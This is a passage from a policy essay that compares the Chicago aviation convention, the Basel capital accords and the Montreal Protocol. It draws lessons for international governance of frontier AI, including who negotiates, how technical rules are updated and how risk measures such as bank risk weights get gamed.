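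The evidence that Japanese banks lost from the agreement is weaker. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), by the American finance scholar John Wagster, examines how the shares of 57 banks in seven countries reacted to news of the accord. Shareholders in the Japanese banks gained about 32 per cent. If investors had expected the rule to strip those banks of their advantage, the shares should have fallen. The concession Japan won had probably removed most of the expected harm. The rule did hurt Japanese banks in the 1990s, but only after a stock market crash that neither side in the negotiations had foreseen.

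Some evidence supports Kapstein's side. The average capital ratio of large banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996, according to a Basel Committee working paper by Patricia Jackson and colleagues (1999). However, the average already exceeded the new minimum before the rule took effect, and markets were also pushing banks to hold more capital. More than a hundred countries later adopted the standard, and the Americans and British had never threatened most of them.

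On balance, Oatley and Nabors explain how the deal came about more convincingly than they explain who bore its costs. Washington seems to have tried to shift costs onto Japanese banks, then given up much of that advantage to get Japan to sign.

### Montreal, 1987

In the early ozone talks, each side proposed its own existing controls as the global rule. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had restricted CFCs in spray cans and wanted everyone to do the same. The European Community had capped its CFC production capacity and wanted a worldwide cap. European factories had so much unused capacity that their output could have grown for years before reaching the limit.

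Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, describes the talks in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Late in 1986 his delegation changed its position and asked for a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. The Community offered a freeze and perhaps a small cut. Its firms exported about a third of the CFCs they made, and the British, French and Italian governments wanted to protect them. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted stronger controls. Britain held the Community's rotating presidency until the end of 1986. The Belgians and then the Danes, who were more favourable to controls, held it in 1987.

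American law gave the United States a reason to push hard for an international agreement. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to act on CFCs, and the agency had agreed to a court-supervised timetable for deciding on new rules. American producers therefore faced possible controls that would not bind their European rivals. Senators also introduced bills to restrict imports from countries that did not limit CFCs, which gave European governments reason to worry too.

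DuPont, an American firm that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had spent years arguing against regulation. It had begun to look for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when regulation came to seem less likely. In September 1986 it publicly supported international limits, and it told officials that substitutes could be ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. The rules were needed because the substitutes would cost more than CFCs.

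European producers suspected that DuPont already had substitutes and wanted a treaty so it could take their customers. Benedick denies that DuPont had a secret lead. DuPont did have less to lose than its earlier opposition to controls had implied, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. A global rule would also protect it from the worst case, having to give up CFCs while its competitors kept selling them. Its decision to support controls probably influenced other governments more by showing that CFCs could be replaced than by endorsing the science.

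The final figure fell between the two positions. Countries would freeze CFC use at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998. Other clauses limited trade with countries outside the treaty and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The fund to help developing countries came only in 1990.

The negotiators also agreed that the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven states had ratified it, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. The United States and the Community each accounted for roughly 30 per cent. If either stayed out, nearly every other user would have had to join for the treaty to take effect, so in practice neither had to fear being bound without the other. By Benedick's account, the Americans had asked late in the talks for a threshold of 90 per cent. That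 would have protected their industry even better, but it would also have let Japan or the Soviet Union block the treaty alone.

The Soviet Union's five-year plan for 1986–1990 included new CFC factories, which a freeze at 1986 levels would have left idle. The delegates therefore wrote Article 2(6), which let a country add the output of such factories to its 1986 baseline. To qualify, a factory had to be under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, provided for in national law before 1987, and finished by the end of 1990. The extra output could not raise the country's annual consumption above half a kilogram per person, or about 140,000 tonnes for the Soviet Union. The clause doesn't name a country, but the Soviet Union was the only major producer that met its conditions.

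Japan worried about limits on CFC-113, a solvent that its electronics firms used to clean circuits. The Montreal Protocol set one limit for the total of five CFCs, weighted by how much each depletes ozone, so Japan could cut the other four first. This did little harm to the ozone layer, because a country that kept using more of one CFC had to cut the others by an equivalent amount.

### What the three deals have in common

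In each case a very small group settled the main terms. More than fifty delegations attended the Chicago conference, but the economic negotiations failed because two of them could not agree, and those two later settled the economic terms between themselves. In Basel, two countries wrote the draft. The Montreal talks were larger, but no treaty was possible until the United States and the European Community agreed on a number.

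Negotiators clearly separated technical from commercial matters only at Chicago. A bank capital rule is commercial because it changes the price of loans, and a limit on CFCs is commercial because it takes away a product. Later negotiators agreed only on a total or a ratio and left governments and firms to decide how to meet it. This kept the most contentious details, such as which factory closes or which loans a bank stops making, out of the talks.

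Concessions to a particular holdout worked where other states offered them. Japan accepted Basel I after winning a rule that let banks count 45 per cent of their unrealised gains on securities as capital, and the Soviet Union ratified the Montreal Protocol in 1988 after receiving a concession of its own. Nobody found terms that would bring the Soviet Union into the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, and it stayed out for 26 years. Both concessions had written limits, which are easier to accept than an open-ended exemption.

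The United States pushed for an agreement in all three cases. In banking and ozone, it did so when American firms faced stricter rules at home, which gave them a reason to want their foreign competitors under the same rules.

These cases succeeded, but deals that start the same way can fail. American and British officials worked out much of the plan for an International Trade Organization after the war, and more than fifty countries signed its charter in Havana in 1948 after many concessions to individual states. Congress never approved the charter, the organization was never created, and only the narrower agreement on tariffs survived.

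### Who should make the first AI deal

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes three efforts under way at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN processes open to everyone.

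A deal between the United States and China comes closest to the Basel precedent, since no other pair of countries has such a large share of frontier AI developers. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) for starting with these two countries and building a wider order later. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for incidents, but neither has presented this as a first draft of rules for other countries. *Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, describes the dialogue as a practical attempt to put guardrails on the two countries' technology rivalry. The United States and China are each other's main competitor, whereas the two countries that struck the first deal in 1987 were allies with the same aim.

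The best-known proposal from a coalition came on 21 September. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three parts:

- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
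- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain levels of capability.

Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and ministers from Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. More countries joined later, and Regroup Playbook put the total at over 30.

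Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compares the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb prefers a similar body within the UN but left its form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN, and he wants the United States and China to join eventually. The article adds that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. They had thus made some concessions to the two absent powers before any negotiation began. The United States and China have not asked for any of these concessions, whereas Japan and the Soviet Union each got something they had asked for.

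The signatories also have less leverage than the groups that struck the earlier deals. The Americans and British could close two financial centres in 1987, while most of the twenty countries mainly use AI that others build. The Commission is an exception because it helps control access to the European market. Støre suggests taking the matter to the G7 and the G20, which Britain will chair next, because they are more focused than the UN. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants Washington to lead on shared international standards for frontier AI. His plan would fix the lack of leverage if Washington agreed to it.

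China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 23 September that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that exclusive "small circles" would split technical standards and leave systems incompatible, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Two months earlier, however, China had founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan among the first signatories to the agreement, which puts the headquarters in Shanghai. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported. No member of the G7 or the European Union had signed in July, so for now its membership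 is also limited, although anyone may apply. Kazakhstan has signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Finnish and Norwegian call, which suggests that smaller states don't feel they have to choose.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has welcomed both. At the Shanghai launch he said that every nation needs a seat at the table, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. On 23 November he asked member states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Universal membership would give poorer countries a say they lacked in 1944 and 1987. The experience of those years also suggests that the 193 delegations will wait for the largest two or three states to settle the most difficult issues.

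About 400 researchers from 34 countries made a more limited proposal on 13 October. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents and eventually make it public. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not, and he attributes recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, who considers the EU's AI Act sufficient for risks from rogue systems. The researchers' plan resembles the work of the Chicago subcommittees. LeCun's objection weakens it less than it weakens broader proposals, because common containment rules would make sense even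 if every incident were an engineering failure.

The US administration rejects an international regulator. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" and that he would not stifle AI's growth (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that the United States supports dialogue but that each country should legislate for its own people. He had taken the same position in February, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Trump also said that the United States leads China "by a lot" and that whoever wins the race wins, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A government that believes it is winning such a race has little reason to accept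 a joint limit unless it thinks the danger is large, and Trump has called the existential threat a hoax.

Some American companies disagree with him. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council at that session, and Regroup Playbook lists Amodei among those who back a global standards body. Their position looks like DuPont's in 1986, but DuPont faced a court timetable and hostile bills in Congress. Because the White House opposes binding rules, American AI firms have less reason to fear strict federal limits that their foreign rivals would escape. The administration can also restrict cooperation among allies. Until 11 October, it blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for testing.

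Regroup Playbook suggests copying the Chicago approach to aviation, with safety standards open to all and disputes over export controls and computing power left to bilateral deals and smaller groups. Safety would be harder to keep separate from competition in AI. Sharing a weather report gives no airline an advantage, but a rival may learn from a model's test results how far ahead its developer is. Incident reports and containment rules seem easier to separate from that competition.

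It is also unclear who would attend. A former chief of staff at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, argues in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee works because its members do roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. In 1987 Volcker could call the Bank of England and reach someone with the power to carry out a deal, but most governments do not yet have such a person for AI.

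## Keeping the rules up to date with the science

A treaty's original terms soon go out of date. The Chicago delegates of 1944 wrote rules for propeller aircraft, and the 50 per cent cut in CFCs that governments agreed in 1987 looked too small within a year. Writing a new treaty each time would take years of talks and then ratification in every country, so all three agreements let governments change the technical rules more quickly. The agreements differ in how much say a government has over a change and how easily it can avoid one it dislikes.

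### Aviation standards

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in the Chicago Convention's annexes and related procedures. Article 37 of the Convention gives it the power to adopt and amend them, so that national rules are as uniform as practicable. Article 54 makes this a duty of the Council, which designates the standards and practices as annexes "for convenience". The annexes are not part of the treaty text, so ICAO can change them without ratification.

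Work on a new standard often begins after a crash. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists accident investigators' recommendations among the sources of new work. A panel of specialists from governments and industry writes a draft. The Air Navigation Commission, made up of 19 experts nominated by states, reviews it, asks every member state for comments and sends a revised text to the Council. Article 90 requires two-thirds of the Council's 36 member states, or 24, to vote in favour.

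Governments then have three months to object, as ICAO's chart of the process shows. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states disapprove, which today would mean 97 governments. According to ICAO, that has not happened in more than 70 years. A government that does nothing has therefore accepted the standard, whereas under an ordinary treaty it would stay free of the obligation.

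So 24 governments, an eighth of the membership, can make a rule for everyone. The rest accept this because each of them can opt out under Article 38. A state that finds a standard impracticable or prefers a different rule doesn't need permission to depart from it, but it must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other states. Canada, for example, sets no upper age limit for airline pilots, although the international standard is 65. Other countries can still refuse to let its older pilots fly in their airspace. No state can opt out over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply directly under Article 12.

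The system's weakness is that some states neither apply a standard nor report that they don't. An airline can't tell these states from compliant ones until an inspector looks, which is partly why ICAO conducts audits.

A new rule takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption, and states normally have to apply it about eight months after that. New equipment can take much longer. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. In November 2015 the Council adopted a standard requiring airlines to track their aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans, and it applied from November 2018. A stricter standard requires new large aircraft in distress to transmit their position automatically every minute. The Council adopted it in 2016 for aircraft built from 2021 but later postponed it, and it took effect in January 2025. In *Optimizing Development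 of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, a paper for ICAO's Assembly, the United States complains about this kind of delay. ICAO sets the date a standard takes effect early in the process, and changing it requires another amendment.

The Council can act quickly when it is worried enough. In February 2016 it banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, effective 1 April, because a fire among them could overwhelm an aircraft's extinguishers.

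### Tightening the ozone treaty

The negotiators at Montreal knew the science was unsettled, so they wrote regular reviews into the treaty. Under Article 6, the parties must reassess their controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. One panel covers the atmosphere, and another covers the effects of ultraviolet light on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, studies which chemicals industry can replace and at what cost.

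After such a review, the parties can adopt an adjustment, which speeds up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already controls. Any party can propose one, and the secretariat must circulate the text at least six months before the meeting. Article 2(9) requires the parties to seek consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment with the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting. Those votes must include a majority of the Article 5 parties, which are developing countries with later deadlines and financial help, and a majority of the other parties.

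Suppose 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote. An adjustment needs at least 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from developed ones. If all 100 developing countries but only 25 developed ones support it, it fails despite having 125 votes. The original 1987 rule required support from parties that accounted for at least half of total consumption, which gave the largest users the most power. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace that requirement with the two majorities.

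An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them. No parliament has to ratify it. The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus and have never outvoted a government. The power to do so probably still affects the talks, because a country that holds out knows the others could go ahead without it.

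The deadline for CFCs in developed countries moved twice in five years:

| Meeting | Cuts from the 1986 level | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | None |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

The terms of 1987 would have allowed a country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 to use a total of 575,000 tonnes from 1996 to 2005. After Copenhagen, it could use none in that period except small amounts for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

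Science was one reason for the change. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and American officials had estimated that emissions would have to fall by about 85 per cent just to stop the concentration from rising. In March 1988 a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the populated northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica. The 1991 assessment found losses in spring and summer too, when people spend more time in the sun. The other reason was that CFCs proved easier to replace than industry had expected.

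Adding a new chemical requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted both kinds of change in London. The adjustment speeding up the CFC phase-out took effect in March 1991, a little over eight months after it was adopted. The amendment adding carbon tetrachloride and several other chemicals needed 20 ratifications and took effect in August 1992.

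The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol shows how long it can take to update a treaty. In October 2016 the parties agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment took effect in January 2019. China accepted it in 2021, and the United States ratified it in October 2022, after a Senate vote of 69 to 27. More than 160 of the 198 parties have now joined.

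The split between adjustments and amendments helps explain why governments agreed to be bound by a vote. A state that ratifies the Protocol can see which chemicals the other parties might later vote to restrict further, and their vote cannot bind it to a ban on any other chemical.

### Engineers on the panel

In the late 1980s, most electronics manufacturers believed they couldn't clean circuit boards without the solvent CFC-113, and American military specifications in effect required it. Officials had no good way to judge whether the manufacturers were right. The technology panel's committee on solvents therefore included engineers from companies that used the chemical, such as AT&T and the Canadian firm Northern Telecom.

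These engineers could try alternatives on their own production lines, and they found several, including cleaning with water and a soldering method that left nothing to clean. Northern Telecom had stopped using CFC-113 by the early 1990s. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives the technology panel much of the credit for the treaty's progress. Engineers exchanged solutions on the committees and used them at work, so the next report could show that a faster phase-out was practical. Governments then tightened the deadline, which gave more companies a reason to look for substitutes.

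These people worked for companies with something to sell or protect, and a panel that depends on industry for its options risks hearing most about the ones industry prefers. The large chemical firms preferred HFCs, which they could make and sell at a good price, to cheap hydrocarbons such as isobutane. Established manufacturers dismissed hydrocarbon refrigerators as a fire risk until an East German firm, with help from Greenpeace, began selling one in 1993.

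Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to fumigate soil, was a harder case. Growers and manufacturers sat on the committee that assessed the alternatives, and its members disagreed for years about how well the alternatives worked. For 2005, when developed countries were due to stop using the gas, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption.

Company engineers were most useful where their employers bought the chemical rather than sold it. An electronics firm lost nothing by giving up CFC-113 if something else cleaned as well, and it already knew from the treaty that the solvent would become scarce. Governments also continued to make the final decisions.

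### The long wait for Basel III

The Basel Committee has no equivalent of an adjustment. Under its charter, members decide by consensus and promise to implement the agreed standards. But the standards are not legally binding, so a country can agree to one in Basel and then spend years arguing about it at home.

Governments moved fairly quickly after the financial crisis. The Committee agreed the main parts of Basel III in 2010, and both the United States and the European Union had written them into their own rules by the summer of 2013. The final part, which limits how far banks can use their own models to reduce their capital requirements, has taken much longer. The Committee agreed it in December 2017 with a starting date of January 2022, then postponed the start to January 2023 because of the pandemic. None of the three largest Western jurisdictions met the later date.

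In July 2023, American regulators proposed raising capital requirements by 16 per cent for the affected banks. The banks campaigned hard against the proposal. In 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a new version with a 9 per cent increase for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), but it went no further. The regulators started again in March 2026. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) reports that they rescinded the 2023 proposal. The new package would reduce capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

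The Federal Reserve still describes the plan as building on the 2017 agreement, with adjustments for American conditions. One adjustment would stop requiring the largest banks to calculate their risk-based capital ratios in two ways. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). If the plan passes, it will lower American capital requirements, which the 2023 version would have raised under the same international standard.

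The European Union has applied most of the final rules since January 2025, but not the part on the trading book, the securities and derivatives that a bank holds to buy and sell. In June 2026, after the EU had already delayed this part by two years, the Commission announced special terms for 2027 to 2029. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* describes them as a three-year delay. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* says they include a multiplier to offset the increase for banks that would otherwise need more capital. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months to object. The longer-term rules are still unsettled. In early December, Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission would probably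 drop one planned concession.

Britain will apply most of the package from January 2027. Banks that want to use their own models for trading risk must wait until January 2028, more than ten years after the agreement. Sam Woods, who runs Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), said in *PRA sets out adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* that the extra time let Britain take account of what others were doing. The Commission gave nearly the same reason and named the United States and Britain as the countries it was watching.

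Each jurisdiction sets its own starting date for banking rules, so the first to apply them risks losing business to the others' banks. The ozone treaty avoided this problem among developed countries by giving them all the same deadline.

### Speed, consent and escape

| | Time needed | Whose consent | How a state avoids the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation standard | About two years to adopt, then about eight months to apply | Two-thirds of a 36-state Council; a majority of all members can block it | Notifies ICAO of a difference |
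| Ozone adjustment | At least six months' notice, then eight to ten months in 1990 and 1992 | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in both groups | Leaves the Protocol |
| Ozone amendment | About two years for the first, longer for late joiners | Each state that ratifies | Does not ratify |
| Basel standard | About three years after 2010; seven or more after 2017 | Every Committee member | Delays or changes its national rule |

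Governments accepted fast rule changes that they could not veto in aviation because each could opt out, and on ozone because they had already agreed to control the chemicals in question. The Basel Committee gives its members both a veto and an easy exit. The American record since 2017 suggests that the exit protects a reluctant government better than the veto, since the United States agreed to the standard and has so far avoided its costs.

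The Basel Committee shouldn't necessarily copy the Montreal Protocol. If the Committee's decisions were binding, Congress might never have let American regulators join it, and a common method that countries apply late may be better than none. The comparison also makes the ozone treaty look a little better than it should, because companies were finding cheap substitutes for CFCs just as the deadlines tightened, and nothing comparable has made bank capital cheaper.

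### Scientific panels for AI

Frontier AI already has something like Montreal's scientific panel. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The first edition appeared in January 2025. By October, the writers were publishing shorter updates because an annual report could not keep pace with the field. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and about 30 countries, including China, nominated advisers. Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back that edition.

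The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Two of the members are American and two are Chinese, but the United States voted against the appointments.

The UN panel presented its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026, at a meeting of 170 countries. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister complain that the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks, and call for a formal channel from the panel into the negotiations before the next meeting in May 2027.

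A channel would be useful, but the ozone panels reported to governments that could change a number in a binding schedule, and AI has no such schedule. Evidence about AI is also harder to get. Any country with the right instruments could measure chlorine in the stratosphere, but most frontier AI research takes place inside companies, as Finlay points out, so an AI panel depends on what those companies publish or choose to share.

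### Who could write AI standards

The United States and China already write AI standards together. Both belong to SC 42, the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which set voluntary standards for industry. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and the American national standards body runs its secretariat. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so neither country has a veto.

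A standard of this kind typically takes about three years. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. A company can meet it without testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The standard is voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules give it some indirect force because they generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. SC 42 could probably agree on vocabulary and test methods. It seems less likely to agree on how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to hold it back, because that would be a political decision.

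Government AI safety institutes know more about dangerous capabilities. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. They have run joint tests to find out why teams get different results from the same model, work that has to come before a common standard. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement and evaluation.

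In Paris on 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies backed a call for independent assessments of AI models, with a public directory of the less sensitive results. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said states could monitor models in different ways, a freedom close to the one Article 38 gives them in aviation.

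The companies are also planning a body of their own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices US brokers under government oversight. Under the proposal, described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the AI companies would fund the organisation and a board with an independent majority would run it. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, whatever its country of origin. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

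By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI themselves, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) first reported. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The three companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce its standards.

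The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He is a competitor, but the ozone experience gives his complaint some weight. The laboratories resemble the CFC producers more than the electronics firms, since they sell the product whose safety they would judge. They also have knowledge that few governments can match, and a standards body without their engineers would probably write poor tests. Under the Montreal Protocol, company engineers advised and governments made the decisions, whereas the planned authority would have nobody above it to make them.

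The White House has meanwhile asked companies to write their own rules under the voluntary accord it signed with six of them in September. After a meeting on 3 December, it announced that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines are much shorter than any in Basel, partly because no other country has to agree.

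### How quickly an AI rule could go stale

AI researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, to compare models. In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search is little help. Experts who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant subject got 65 per cent right. The best system based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 39 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

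In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored about 77 per cent on the most reliable 198 questions, compared with 70 per cent for the experts it had recruited. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92 per cent, which left little room for better models to score higher. In two years the benchmark had gone from very hard to nearly useless for comparing the best models.

If governments had set out in November 2023 to require special safeguards for any model that matched the experts on this test, at ICAO's usual pace they would have adopted the rule in November 2025 and applied it from July 2026. By then the best models would have matched the experts for 22 months, and many cheaper models would also have reached that level. The rule would have come too late for the first models it was meant for, and it would then have applied the same requirements to nearly every capable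 model. If a panel had reported every four years, as in the ozone treaty, the entire rise in scores could have happened between two reports.

Governments could avoid some of this by putting a lasting duty, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release, in the main agreement and leaving the choice of tests to an annex that experts can revise. The European Union's AI Act partly works this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that figure by delegated act, the same tool it used for the trading-book rules.

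Rivals would find it hardest to agree on who controls the annex. A new test could catch one country's models but not another's, so Washington and Beijing would each want a veto or a way to opt out. A veto could keep a test in place long after advances in models had made it outdated. An opt-out like the Chicago Convention's would allow faster changes, and the other side would at least know which tests a country had refused, provided it reported them honestly.

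## Choosing a common measure of risk

Rival states can't hold each other to a rule that banks must be sound or AI systems must be safe, because each government would decide for itself what that meant. They need a number that both can calculate the same way and compare with an agreed limit. But once money depends on the number, firms look for ways to improve it without reducing the risk it measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials rely on them for control, and economists now call this Goodhart's law.

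### Capital and risk weights

The simplest measure of a bank's safety is its capital divided by its total assets. The Basel Committee chose instead to count risky assets more heavily than safe ones. Its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) lists three advantages of this weighting. Weighting allows a fairer comparison of countries whose banks do different kinds of business, makes it easier to include promises to lend that don't appear on the balance sheet, and doesn't discourage banks from holding safe assets that they can sell quickly.

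Under the 1988 agreement, a bank multiplied each asset by one of five weights, from 0 to 100 per cent, and needed capital worth at least 8 per cent of the result. Suppose a bank held 100 each in government bonds, home mortgages and company loans:

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 |
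| Total | 300 | | 150 |

The bank needed capital of 8 per cent of 150, or 12. It would have needed 24 if it had put all 300 into company loans, and none if it had put everything into government bonds.

Politics influenced the weights. The Committee considered one weight for domestic borrowers and a higher one for all foreign borrowers, but seven of its countries belonged to the European Community and were committed to treating one another's governments and banks the same as their own. So it gave lower weights to borrowers in OECD countries, most of which were rich. Under this rule, bonds issued by the United States and by Greece both got a weight of zero.

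Banks soon found assets that were riskier than their weights implied. A loan to a stable multinational and a loan to a struggling builder required the same capital, but the builder paid more interest. The rules also favored short-term lending. A promise to lend a company $100 million required $4 million of capital if it ran for more than a year and nothing if it ran for less, so banks sold credit lines that lasted 364 days and then renewed them. A loan to a bank outside the OECD required five times as much capital if it ran for more than a year. This was one reason foreign banks made short loans to Thai banks in the 1990s, and Thailand's crisis of 1997 worsened when they refused to renew those loans.

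Repackaging mortgages as bonds did more damage. From 2001, American rules gave top-rated mortgage-backed bonds a risk weight of 20 per cent. A bank with $100 million of mortgages needed $4 million of capital, but if it swapped them for top-rated bonds backed by similar mortgages, it needed only $1.6 million. Many of these bonds lost much of their value in 2007 and 2008. Most European banks still gave Greek government bonds a weight of zero in 2012, when Greece restructured its debt and private holders gave up more than half of the face value.

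### Letting banks measure their own risk

The Committee knew that five weights were too few. In 2004 it agreed on Basel II, which let large banks set the weights with their own models if their supervisors approved. For each borrower, the bank estimated the probability of default within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimated how much of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted. A common formula then turned these estimates into an amount of capital meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand.

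A small change in a bank's estimate could greatly reduce the capital it had to hold. Suppose a bank has $100 million of company loans with two and a half years to run, and expects to lose 45 per cent of what it is owed if a borrower defaults. If it puts the probability of default at 0.5 per cent a year, the formula gives a risk weight of about 70 per cent, and the bank must hold $5.6 million in capital. If it puts the probability at 0.25 per cent, the weight is about 49 per cent and the required capital falls to about $4 million.

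A supervisor would struggle to prove the lower estimate wrong. Among 200 such companies, the higher estimate implies one default a year and the lower implies one every two years, so telling them apart would take many years of records. The bank earns a better return on its capital if it uses the lower estimate.

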